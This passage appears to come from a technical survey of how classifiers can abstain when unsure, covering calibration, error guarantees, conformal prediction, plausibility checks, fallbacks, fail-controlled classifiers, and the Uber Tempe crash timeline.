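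They compared confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five random starting points. The thesis gives these figures for three networks of increasing size. The shortfall is the area between the real and ideal curves. Each ensemble has five members.

| Network | Score | Shortfall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Largest share | 0.086 | 0.142 |
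| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| | Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Largest share | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Largest share | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly changed the shortfall. The ensemble reduced the shortfall by about a quarter because averaging changes the order of the cases, but it takes about five times the computation. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 helped most, cutting the shortfall by more than half. An engineer who wants a system that abstains well may do better to improve the classifier than to refine its confidence score.

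Some calibration methods can make abstention worse. Histogram binning gives every label in a bin the same confidence, so confidence can no longer be used to choose which of them to withhold first.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether a better score is possible. They trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's features, whether each of the classifier's labels was wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score doesn't use. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, the second network added little. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car models, it added much more when the score was the largest share, with or without temperature scaling. With the ensembles, it added little on any of the three datasets.

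Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the ideal score separates right answers from wrong ones even where the input does not determine the class. In a smaller experiment, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, had a shortfall of 0.107 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The shortfall was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. The researchers attribute this difference to ambiguity, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, and low agreement also picks out questions that are simply hard for a model.

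### Cut-offs with a guarantee

The 1.4% risk in the example was measured on only 700 answers, and the true rate could be higher. If the engineer fixes the cut-off before taking the measurement, ten errors in 700 independent cases imply, by standard binomial statistics, that the true rate is below about 2.4% with 95% confidence.

This calculation fails if the engineer tries many cut-offs on the same cases and keeps the one with the best result, because some cut-offs look good by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an algorithm that corrects for this. The user sets a maximum error rate and a level of confidence. The algorithm then searches for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and it divides the permitted chance of a false guarantee among the cut-offs it tries. With 1,000 cases, it tries about ten cut-offs. To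 keep the overall confidence at 95%, the upper limit on the error rate at each cut-off must hold with 99.5% confidence, which raises the limit for ten errors in 700 from 2.4% to about 3%.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. The algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the test images. The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system then has to abstain more often, and there may be no usable cut-off.

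Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), gives a set of labels instead of one label or none. In a common version, the engineer runs the classifier on held-out cases and records the share it gives to each case's true class. If there are 999 cases and the sets should contain the true class 90% of the time, the cut-off is the 900th-largest recorded share. For each new input, the system returns every class whose share is at least the cut-off.

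If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the share for its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of all true-class shares. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the top 900 and so of reaching the cut-off. With a cut-off of 15%, the system returns "car or truck" for the object with shares of 78.2%, 17.8% and 4.0%, and only "car" for one with shares of 97%, 2% and 1%.

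Returning a set of possible labels suits ambiguous inputs, but even if 90% of all sets contain the true class, sets with one label may be right less often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true class, as a 90% guarantee permits, and 200 sets contain every class on the list. Those 200 cannot miss, so all 100 misses are among the other 800, an error rate of 12.5%. If the system answers only when the set contains a single label, the engineer needs a separate limit on the errors in those answers. Researchers in this field call the share of sets that contain the true class "coverage", which can be confused with the share of inputs answered. If an input's class is not on the list, no set can contain it, and the system may still return a single wrong label.

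### Rare failures and changed inputs

Safety-critical systems often need error rates far below 1%, and test data then become the limit. Suppose the system answers n independent cases without an error. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 answered cases and no errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the system answers 70% of its inputs, 30,000 answers require about 43,000 labelled inputs.

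Raising the cut-off doesn't avoid this, because a stricter system answers fewer test cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, even if the system made no errors on the 500 it was most confident about, that would only show that the error rate was below 0.6%. The cases must also be independent. Thirty thousand video frames from a few drives show the same streets and vehicles repeatedly, so they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent cases would. Reactor engineers can generate more accidents on a simulator, but the limit on the error rate then applies only to simulated accidents.

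All these guarantees assume that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the 700 answers in the example include 650 daytime images with 2 errors and 50 night images with 8. The error rate is then 0.3% by day, 16% by night and 1.4% overall. If the vehicle later drives mostly at night and half of its answers concern night images, the overall rate rises to about 8% with the same classifier and cut-off. That is the rate the system would have had in the original test if it had never abstained. The guarantees give no information about kinds of input that were missing from the test.

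Rabanser and Papernot measured the effect of such changes with CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The thesis reports a shortfall from the ideal curve of 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the strongest corruption. The networks made more mistakes, and their confidence was less useful for identifying those mistakes. The shortfall also grew when the researchers tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. They recommend pairing abstention with a separate test that detects when the inputs have changed.

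A guarantee that holds on average can also hide differences between groups of people. Citing Jones and colleagues (2021), Rabanser and Papernot warn that a system may abstain disproportionately on some groups, and they recommend measuring each group separately.

### A claim of zero error

Tran and Aygun, in *WisdomNet* (2021), claim that a classifier can reach 0% error by rejecting around 10% of its inputs.

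Tran and Aygun train a network to abstain instead of applying a cut-off to the largest share. They first train an ordinary two-class network, then relabel the training examples it still gets wrong as "reject". Next they add a third output to the network and continue training on the relabelled examples alone. The network learns to reject those examples and similar ones, including some it had labelled correctly. Tran and Aygun consider many of those correct labels lucky guesses.

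The network made no errors on any of the following test sets. The last column gives the 3/n limit, where n is the number of cases the network answered.

| Test set | Cases | Error before | Rejected | Upper limit on error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 1.76% | 10.05% | 5.9% |
| Banknotes | 137 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Ionosphere radar signals | 81 | 3.71% | 13.58% | 4.3% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,991 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.16% |
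| Cats and dogs | 400 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

On the three smallest sets, the original networks made only a few errors each, and the upper limit is higher than their error rate, so the zeros there are consistent with no improvement. The results for digits and pets are better evidence of improvement, because the upper limit is well below the original error rate.

Even these limits hold only if the researchers chose when to stop training without looking at the test cases. They give no stopping rule, leaving the question to future work. They note that training for too long could make the network reject everything, while stopping as soon as the training error reaches zero may not be enough. If they stopped when the test errors disappeared, zero test errors were guaranteed and 3/n does not apply.

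How much coverage is lost also depends on the original classifier. On one split of the banknote data, the network rejected up to half of the cases when the original accuracy was below about 91%. More classes made the method harder to use. With five digits, a network with a single reject output rejected more than half of the cases. Using one reject output per class reduced this to 9.8% with no errors, but the rejection rate for all ten digits was much higher.

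Tran and Aygun argue that an ordinary cut-off would have to reject far more, because some wrong labels have shares above 95%. That is plausible, but they give no figures for a cut-off on the same data, so their method's advantage over a cut-off is unknown. Their method also learns only from mistakes on known classes, so it isn't specifically trained to reject novel inputs.

### Language models that answer the unanswerable

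Measuring doubt is harder in a language model because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For multiple-choice questions, Rabanser and Papernot used the highest probability the model gave to any candidate for the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word). Free-form replies have no equally simple score, so *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain in words. A reply counted as an abstention if it included an admission of ignorance, an expression of uncertainty or an explanation of why the question had no definite answer.

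The researchers tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered directly. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. One example gives a dog's dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some questions by removing background information from ordinary mathematics and science problems, and kept the originals to check that the models still answered those. A smaller language model judged the replies and matched human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

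The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost 0% on a medical set. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science, the subjects these models are trained for. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about scores that reward guessing.

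The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Some of these failures therefore seem to occur when the model turns doubt into a decision. But doubts in the written reasoning are an unreliable signal. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well, it counted more abstentions on questions that did have an answer. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain worked better, increasing abstention without a significant rise in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt, however, that it improves the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

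These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, though the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested also answered too often.

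## Checking an answer against background knowledge

Confidence scores, ensembles and distance measures draw on the classifier's outputs and its training data. Detecting some errors requires other information, such as how common a fault is, how fast a person can run or what the same object was a moment ago. Engineers can add a check that uses this information after the classifier answers, and the check may reject a label that the classifier gave with 98% confidence.

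### Base rates

Suppose a classifier sorts sensor readings into "normal" and one rare fault. The engineer trains it on equal numbers of faulty and normal cases, because otherwise it could score well by answering "normal" every time. A faulty machine is 50 times as likely as a normal one to produce a particular reading. Since the two classes were equally common in training, the classifier puts the odds of a fault at 50 to 1 and reports a probability of 50/51, or 98%. This confidence would be calibrated on a balanced test set.

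In the field, the fault occurs once per 10,000 cases, so the odds before anyone looks at the reading are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' theorem multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence:

posterior odds = 50 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.005

A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here gives about 0.5%. Counting machines gives the same result. Of a million machines, 100 are faulty and 999,900 are normal. If such readings appear in half of the faulty machines and 1% of the normal ones, they come from 50 faulty machines and 9,999 normal ones. The probability of a fault is then 50 out of 10,049, or about 0.5%.

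The engineer can make this correction without retraining, by multiplying the reported odds by the odds of a fault in the field and dividing by the odds of a fault in the training data. The correction works only if faults look the same in the field as they did in training. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) balanced their skin-lesion dataset by discarding some images from the larger class. If melanoma is rarer in a clinic than in the balanced dataset, the classifier's probabilities would need the same correction.

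The right base rate also depends on when people use the system. If operators consult it only after an alarm, and one alarm in 100 comes from this fault, the same reading gives a 34% probability that the fault is present.

### Physical limits

A physical check tests whether a measurement falls in the range possible for the labelled class, then passes the label or reports a conflict. Suppose a vehicle's camera system labels an object "pedestrian", and the tracking software calculates that it moved 3 metres in a tenth of a second. That is 108 km/h, so either the label or the measurement is wrong. The tracker may have mistaken two people in successive images for the same person. Engineers therefore need to know how often the measurement is wrong before using it to overrule a label.

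Checking an answer against a fixed range catches only gross errors. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes a more detailed test. A neural network estimates the position, size and heading of another vehicle from one radar measurement. A physical model then calculates the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, allowing for hidden edges and spinning wheels. The program compares the expected and measured echoes by number, strength and position along the vehicle's edges. The resulting score, a Wasserstein distance, reflects roughly how far one pattern has to shift to match the other.

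Engert and colleagues' method improved heading accuracy by about 19% over the network alone on 1,192 frames of real radar data. It uses a mismatch to correct the estimate rather than withhold it, so the result doesn't show how well the score would work as a reason to abstain. The method also doesn't depend on how common a heading is, which matters for rare events.

### Consistency over time

Objects rarely change class, so a system can compare each label with the labels it gave the same object a moment earlier. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes such checks, written as short programs that take a model's recent inputs and outputs and score how serious an apparent error is. One flags cars whose detections flicker on and off in a video. Another flags objects that the laser scanner detects but the camera system doesn't. A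 third flags heart-rhythm diagnoses that switch back and forth within seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

None of the checks needed more than 60 lines of code, and 88% to 100% of the cases they flagged were real errors. Some of these errors were among the model's most confident answers, so a confidence cut-off would have missed them. The percentages cover only flagged cases, and a check that is almost always right when it flags something can still miss most errors. The models are also several years old. Kang and colleagues note that similar errors contributed to a fatal crash of an automated vehicle, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated.

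Requiring the same label in three of five video frames can reduce errors, but it delays the answer. If each frame had a 5% chance of a wrong label and the errors were independent, the chance of three or more wrong labels in five frames would be about 0.1%. The real benefit is smaller because consecutive frames share the same light and viewing angle, so errors tend to repeat. At ten frames per second, five frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

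*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that checks sequences without relying on labels. It compares a network's internal features with those of reference observations and applies rules about the order in which the matches should occur. This avoids errors in converting features to labels, but the monitor will still make mistakes if the features leave out an important detail.

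### Rules between labels

A system that gives several labels to one object can contradict itself within a single image. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical rules for 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. The 41 possible labels cover road users and traffic lights, their actions and their locations. Most of the rules (214) forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others restrict actions to certain road users. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

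The check tests the set of labels for one object against every rule and returns any that the set breaks. Giunchiglia and colleagues applied it to six video models, which predict every label whose score exceeds a threshold. At each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. The more accurate models did not reliably break fewer rules.

These figures probably exaggerate how absurd the predictions were. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, which require at least one road user or traffic light and, for road users, a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, and high thresholds remove labels, so many violations may have been missing labels. Even so, all six models predicted traffic lights that were red and green at once.

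If a classifier abstained every time its prediction broke a rule, fewer than one prediction in ten would remain. Giunchiglia and colleagues instead changed the predicted labels until they satisfied the rules. Changing as few labels as possible made every model slightly less accurate, but weighting the changes by how reliable each label was avoided this loss. The best system also learned from the rules in training. It never broke a rule, and it scored slightly higher than its underlying model, 31.81 compared with 30.78 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. For safety, forcing a classifier to choose between red and green may still be worse than letting it give no answer about a traffic light.

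Newer systems build the rules into the probabilities. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes predictors that give forbidden combinations a lower probability, or provably zero. Suppose a network gives a light a 60% chance of being red and, independently, a 50% chance of being green. The chances are then 30% for both, 30% for red alone, 20% for green alone and 20% for neither. If the rules say a light can't be both, removing that combination and rescaling the rest gives 43% for red alone, 29% for green alone and 29% for neither. These numbers are consistent with the rules, but an engineer who sees only them won't know that the network had given an impossible combination a 30% chance, which could be a reason to abstain.

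Running such rules inside a large network takes a lot of memory, though *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) reports a method that cut the requirement from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains a more basic limit, which is that rules apply to what the network has recognised and not to the image. A network can therefore report a red light as green without breaking any rule.

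### Near misses and absurd errors

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Making Better Mistakes* for measuring how severe an error is, since mistaking a person for a tree is worse than mistaking a lamppost for one. They arrange the classes in a hierarchy, with specific classes at the bottom and broader groups above them. The severity of an error is the height of the lowest group that contains both the true class and the predicted one. If cars and trucks share the group "vehicle" directly above them, confusing the two has severity 1. Confusing a car with a lamppost has severity 2 if the lowest group containing both is "object", one level higher.

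"Making Better Mistakes" found that the best image classifiers made far fewer errors than they had years earlier, but their remaining errors were about as severe as before. The paper then tests two ways to train networks to avoid severe errors. One puts a heavier penalty on mistakes between broad groups, and the other, soft labels, gives partial credit to related classes. The table shows results on 608 classes arranged in a tree of height 13.

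| Training method | Error rate | Average severity per error | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Heavier penalty on broad mistakes | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The average error became milder, but there were more errors, and the total severity rose. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) counted errors at each level of severity and found that the special training had mostly added mild errors. Adding mild errors lowers the average even if every severe error remains. For example, if a network with ten errors of severity 8 makes ten more of severity 2, its average falls from 8 to 5.

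Karthik and colleagues applied the general cost rule from decision theory to the outputs of an unmodified network, using heights in the tree as the costs. If the posteriors are 0.4 for lamppost, 0.3 for car and 0.3 for truck, then with the severities above, "lamppost" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and "car" has 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. The system therefore answers "car", although "lamppost" is the most likely class.

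They also proved that this method can never change an answer with a posterior above 0.5. Switching to another class gains at most h, the height of the group that contains both classes, and only if the first answer was wrong. If the first answer was right, switching loses h. When the first answer is more likely right than wrong, the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. The method therefore can't correct absurd answers that the classifier gives with high confidence. It barely changed the severity of mistakes in the top answers, but it greatly improved the ranking of the alternatives, which would help a system that offers a shortlist.

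The proof assumes that costs come from a tree and are the same in both directions. With unequal costs, as in the pedestrian example, a class with a 12% posterior can still be the best answer. Costs based on a tree of meanings can also fail to reflect danger. In WordNet, the dictionary behind many of these trees, a person and a tree are both organisms and a lamppost is an artefact, so mistaking a person for a tree counts as a milder error than mistaking a person for a lamppost. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) proposes scoring trees in which testers set the penalties.

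Recent methods have made errors less severe without making them more frequent. When the network in *H²EDL* (2026) misidentified an aircraft model, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier of about the same accuracy. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour et al., 2026) reports fewer and milder errors on bone-marrow cells, where confusing neighbouring stages of maturity matters much less than confusing two cell lineages. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) counted severe mistakes directly, as Karthik and colleagues recommend, and found fewer on four of five image collections.

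All these scores require the true class, which a system in use doesn't have, but it can still measure the distance between two of its own answers. If an object's label changes from "car" to "truck" between frames, the system might continue as normal or fall back on "vehicle". A change from "car" to "pedestrian" is a stronger reason to withhold both labels.

### Intermediate concepts and second networks

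A classifier that gives its label in one step leaves little for anyone to check. Joren and colleagues split the task. One set of networks estimates whether an image shows certain concepts, such as irregular blood vessels in a skin lesion, and a second model predicts the diagnosis from the concepts. Their safeguard carries the doubt about the concepts through to the label:

P(label) = sum over all combinations of concepts of P(label given the combination) × P(combination)

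Suppose a lesion has an 80% chance of showing irregular dots and a 60% chance of showing irregular vessels. The second model gives a 95% probability of melanoma when both are present, 60% with dots alone, 50% with vessels alone and 5% with neither. A system that rounds each concept to "present" reports 95%. Weighting the four probabilities by how likely each combination is gives 0.48 × 95 + 0.32 × 60 + 0.12 × 50 + 0.08 × 5, or about 71%. If the cut-off is 90%, the safeguard abstains.

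It can then ask an expert about a concept. To choose which, it calculates

gain = q(1 − q) × (P(label) if present − P(label) if absent)²

where q is the estimated chance that the concept is present. In the example, the dots have a gain of 0.038 and the vessels 0.033, so the system asks about the dots first, although it is less sure about the vessels. If the expert confirms both, the probability rises to 95% and the system answers.

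On a set of melanoma images with a 95% accuracy target, the safeguard alone answered 4.3% of the cases. With a 20% budget for expert confirmations, it answered 52.86%. These percentages fit a test set of 70 images, which would mean it went from 3 answers to 37. Even if all 37 were correct, one could only conclude that the error rate is below about 8%. The experts were simulated and always right. On a related skin-cancer task with the same target, the safeguard answered nothing, with or without confirmations. On one bird dataset, an ordinary network without concepts answered 86% of the cases, compared with 74% for the safeguard alone.

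Other designs use a second network to check the first one's answer. Mol and colleagues tested such a design in 2003, before modern deep learning, on fifteen simulated reactor accidents. Earlier networks could follow a transient as it developed or answer "don't know", but doing both was difficult. In the new design, the first network identified an accident from a short moving window of recent measurements. The second tested that answer against the measurements, one variable at a time, and the system returned "don't know" if the test failed.

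Like the members of an ensemble, two networks trained on the same simulations may fail together. If the first is wrong on 2% of inputs and the second misses 5% of those errors, 0.1% of inputs produce an undetected error. If both networks usually fail on the same readings, so that the second misses 60% of the errors, the figure is 1.2%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, warns that shared failures can defeat several safeguards at once and recommends testing them together as well as separately. A check that uses separate information, like the comparison of a reactor diagnosis with valve positions and pump status, is less exposed to this problem.

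### When the unlikely report is true

Accidents are unlikely, so a filter that removes unlikely labels may remove the most important report. In the base-rate example, the corrected posterior is 0.5%. A filter that suppresses every label below 1% would spare the operators 9,999 false alarms per million cases, but it would also hide 50 real faults, half of all that occur. To reach a posterior of 50%, the evidence would have to favor a fault by about 10,000 to 1.

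This harm barely shows up in ordinary tests. If a class makes up one case in 10,000, a filter that suppresses every true report of it lowers overall accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. An engineer has to measure separately how often the filter suppresses true reports of rare, dangerous classes, using test cases chosen for the purpose.

Logical rules carry the same risk if they describe what usually happens. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people break it. They kept only rules that held for every label in their videos, but those videos cover about three hours of driving. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists two of the rules they kept, that a motorbike cannot be a bus and that a traffic light cannot turn left. The first is true by definition, but the second fails if a truck carries the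 light around a corner. A faulty signal can also show red and green together, and a system that enforces a rule against this would hide the fault from the driver.

One reply is to test whether a label fits the evidence and ignore how rare the class is. A broken steam line is rare, but it has known effects on pressure and flow. If the sensors show those effects, the label should pass. Engert and colleagues' radar check works this way, accepting an unusual heading if the echoes match it. This keeps true reports from being rejected, provided the sensors survive the accident and the physical model still applies. It doesn't remove the false alarms, because the 9,999 normal machines in the example also produced readings that looked like the fault.

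Engineers can also exempt dangerous classes from the filter. A "steam line break" label would then always reach the operator, while the filter would still withhold implausible labels for harmless faults. As with the pedestrian warnings, this is worthwhile if a missed fault is bad enough compared with a false alarm. At a posterior of 0.5%, it has to be about 200 times as bad. A major reactor accident seems to meet that threshold easily, unless operators start to ignore the alarms. Engineers must also list the dangerous classes in advance, which is impossible for a fault that nobody anticipated.

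The third option is to replace the suppressed label with a request for inspection. The system asks the operator to check a particular pressure gauge instead of announcing a steam line break. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If the gauge also favours a break by 50 to 1, the posterior rises from 0.5% to 20%, and a further check of the same strength raises it to 93%. Three moderately strong signs can therefore establish an event when one would not be enough, and the operator gets no confident false diagnosis in the meantime.

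These requests could follow Joren and colleagues' method of choosing questions, but the method would need a change for rare dangers. The factor q(1 − q) is almost zero when the system gives a concept a very low probability of being present. If it estimates a 0.1% chance of a broken pipe, the gain from asking about the pipe can't exceed 0.001, so it will nearly always ask about something else. Multiplying the gain by the harm a missed accident would cause would rank that question higher.

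## What happens after the system abstains

Abstaining makes people safer only if the system then does something safe. The penalty of 5 for abstaining in the pedestrian example assumes that a vehicle slows down when it has no label. Engineers call such a response the fallback, and they have to choose it before they set a cut-off because it largely determines the penalty for abstaining.

### Five fallbacks and the time they need

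The simplest fallback is to measure again. A camera may take a new image every tenth of a second, while a nurse may need a minute or more to photograph an eye again. A second measurement helps if the problem was temporary, such as glare or a blink, but not if the lens is dirty or the room is dark. It is impossible if the event is over or the sensor has failed.

The system can also pass the input to a second classifier, which usually takes a fraction of a second. This works best if the second classifier uses different information. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that cannot classify a road sign confidently and checks GPS data. A second classifier with the same list of faults cannot correctly identify a novel fault either.

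A coarser label takes almost no extra time, because the system only has to add up posteriors. If a traffic camera system gives a car a 55% chance of being a Volvo and a 43% chance of being a Ford, it can label it "car" with 98% confidence. That is enough to count traffic but not to find a stolen Volvo. A coarser label also fails when the possible classes call for different actions. The object with posteriors of 0.48 for car, 0.40 for truck and 0.12 for pedestrian is a "vehicle" with 88% confidence, but that label ignores the 12% chance of a pedestrian, which accounts for most of the danger. If the object belongs to no class on the list, the individual posteriors are unreliable, and so is their sum.

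Handing the case to a person can take seconds if that person is a driver, or weeks if they are a medical specialist. The handoff fails if the person is absent or inattentive, and it helps little if they have no information or expertise that the machine lacks. How well people decide once they receive the case is an empirical question.

The last option is to stop. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 3 seconds and 29 metres to stop. Railway systems already treat a component as faulty if it misses several messages in a row, so Khokhar and colleagues expect repeated rejections to bring such a system to a safe state. They point out that aircraft cannot stop and have to cope with the missing answer in flight. A reactor can shut down, but its fuel still needs cooling, so the operators have to find out what went wrong.

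A system can try several fallbacks in turn if there is time. If the same car is 4 seconds from an obstacle, it is about 80 metres away. It needs 29 metres to stop, so it can travel for about 51 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before it has to brake. In that time it could take about 25 more images or run a second classifier, but it could not wait for a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over.

### Turning errors into rejections

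Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs for what they call a fail-controlled classifier, which is meant to replace wrong answers with rejections because the surrounding system can prepare for a missing answer more easily than for a wrong one. Each output is correct, wrong or rejected, and a rejection may replace either a right or a wrong answer from the original classifier.

One of their experiments used records of computer network traffic, which a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had to label as normal or as an attack. Per 1,000 records, one of the designs gave these results:

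| | Original label right | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Rejected | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The design removed about four-fifths of the errors but also withheld 125 correct labels. Of the 223 rejections, 98 (44%) prevented an error. Under Chow's rule, these rejections are worthwhile if an abstention is less than 44% as harmful as an error.

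Five of the designs check a single classifier. An input check can reject an input before the classifier runs. An output check rejects labels with low confidence, and a safety wrapper combines both checks. A watchdog timer rejects an answer if the computation takes an unusually long or short time, and a self-checking classifier has a built-in confidence check. Khokhar and colleagues did not test the last two, because the timer depends on the hardware and standard classifiers have no built-in confidence check.

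The other four combine several checked classifiers. Recovery blocks run them in sequence and return the first answer that passes its check. Voting runs them in parallel and rejects the input unless enough agree. Weighted voting also gives the more reliable classifiers more influence. Stacking trains a further classifier to make the final decision from their answers and rejections.

The table shows results for the random forest with the three designs that check a single classifier. The output check and the wrapper required a confidence of at least 80%.

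| Data | Design | Wrong before | Wrong after | Rejected | Rejections that prevented an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Input check | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44.1% |
| | Output check | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 29.7% |
| | Safety wrapper | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Air and oil leaks | Input check | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.6% |
| | Output check | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
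| | Safety wrapper | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.2% |
| Software errors | Input check | 6.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 66.1% |
| | Output check | 6.2% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 21.2% |
| | Safety wrapper | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52.3% |

The output check had almost no effect here because the random forest was nearly always more than 80% confident, even when it was wrong. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the same check cut errors on the network data from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62.1% of the records. A fixed cut-off on uncalibrated confidence can therefore have very different effects on two classifiers. Khokhar and colleagues chose the 80% cut-off after seeing the experimental results, so one fixed in advance might do worse.

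The leak data gave an almost ideal result, but it may not carry over to other systems. Oil leaks, which the researchers had left out of the classifier's training data, made up about 12% of the test set, close to the original error rate. The input check rejected all of them. The paper names the algorithms behind the input check but not the examples used to train them. If those examples included oil leaks, the fault was new only to the classifier.

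The input check worked much less well on photographs. With the DenseNet network, averaged over three image collections, it rejected 3.2% of the images and left 18.1% wrong, while the output check rejected 32.7% and left 5.1% wrong. These figures may be unreliable, because Khokhar and colleagues also report that the input check rejected at least 83% of the deliberately altered images. Those made up a fifth of the test set, so an overall rejection rate of 3.2% seems impossible.

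Voting reduced errors most across the datasets. In recovery blocks, which try classifiers in sequence, a badly chosen last classifier can undo the earlier checks. One sequence of four classifiers rejected 98% of the unfamiliar leak cases. When the researchers added a fifth, a decision tree that always reports full confidence, the sequence rejected none, because the tree answered every input that the first four had rejected.

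Stacking rejected none of the unfamiliar cases in the three non-image datasets either, but it made the answers more accurate. An earlier paper by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, had ruled out such a gain. The gain was possible because the data had only two classes, normal and anomalous, so the final classifier could learn to treat a rejection as a sign of an anomaly. A new kind of attack would then be correctly labeled "anomalous". This would not work for a reactor aid that has to name the fault.

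### An unknown object in the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

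| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
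| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

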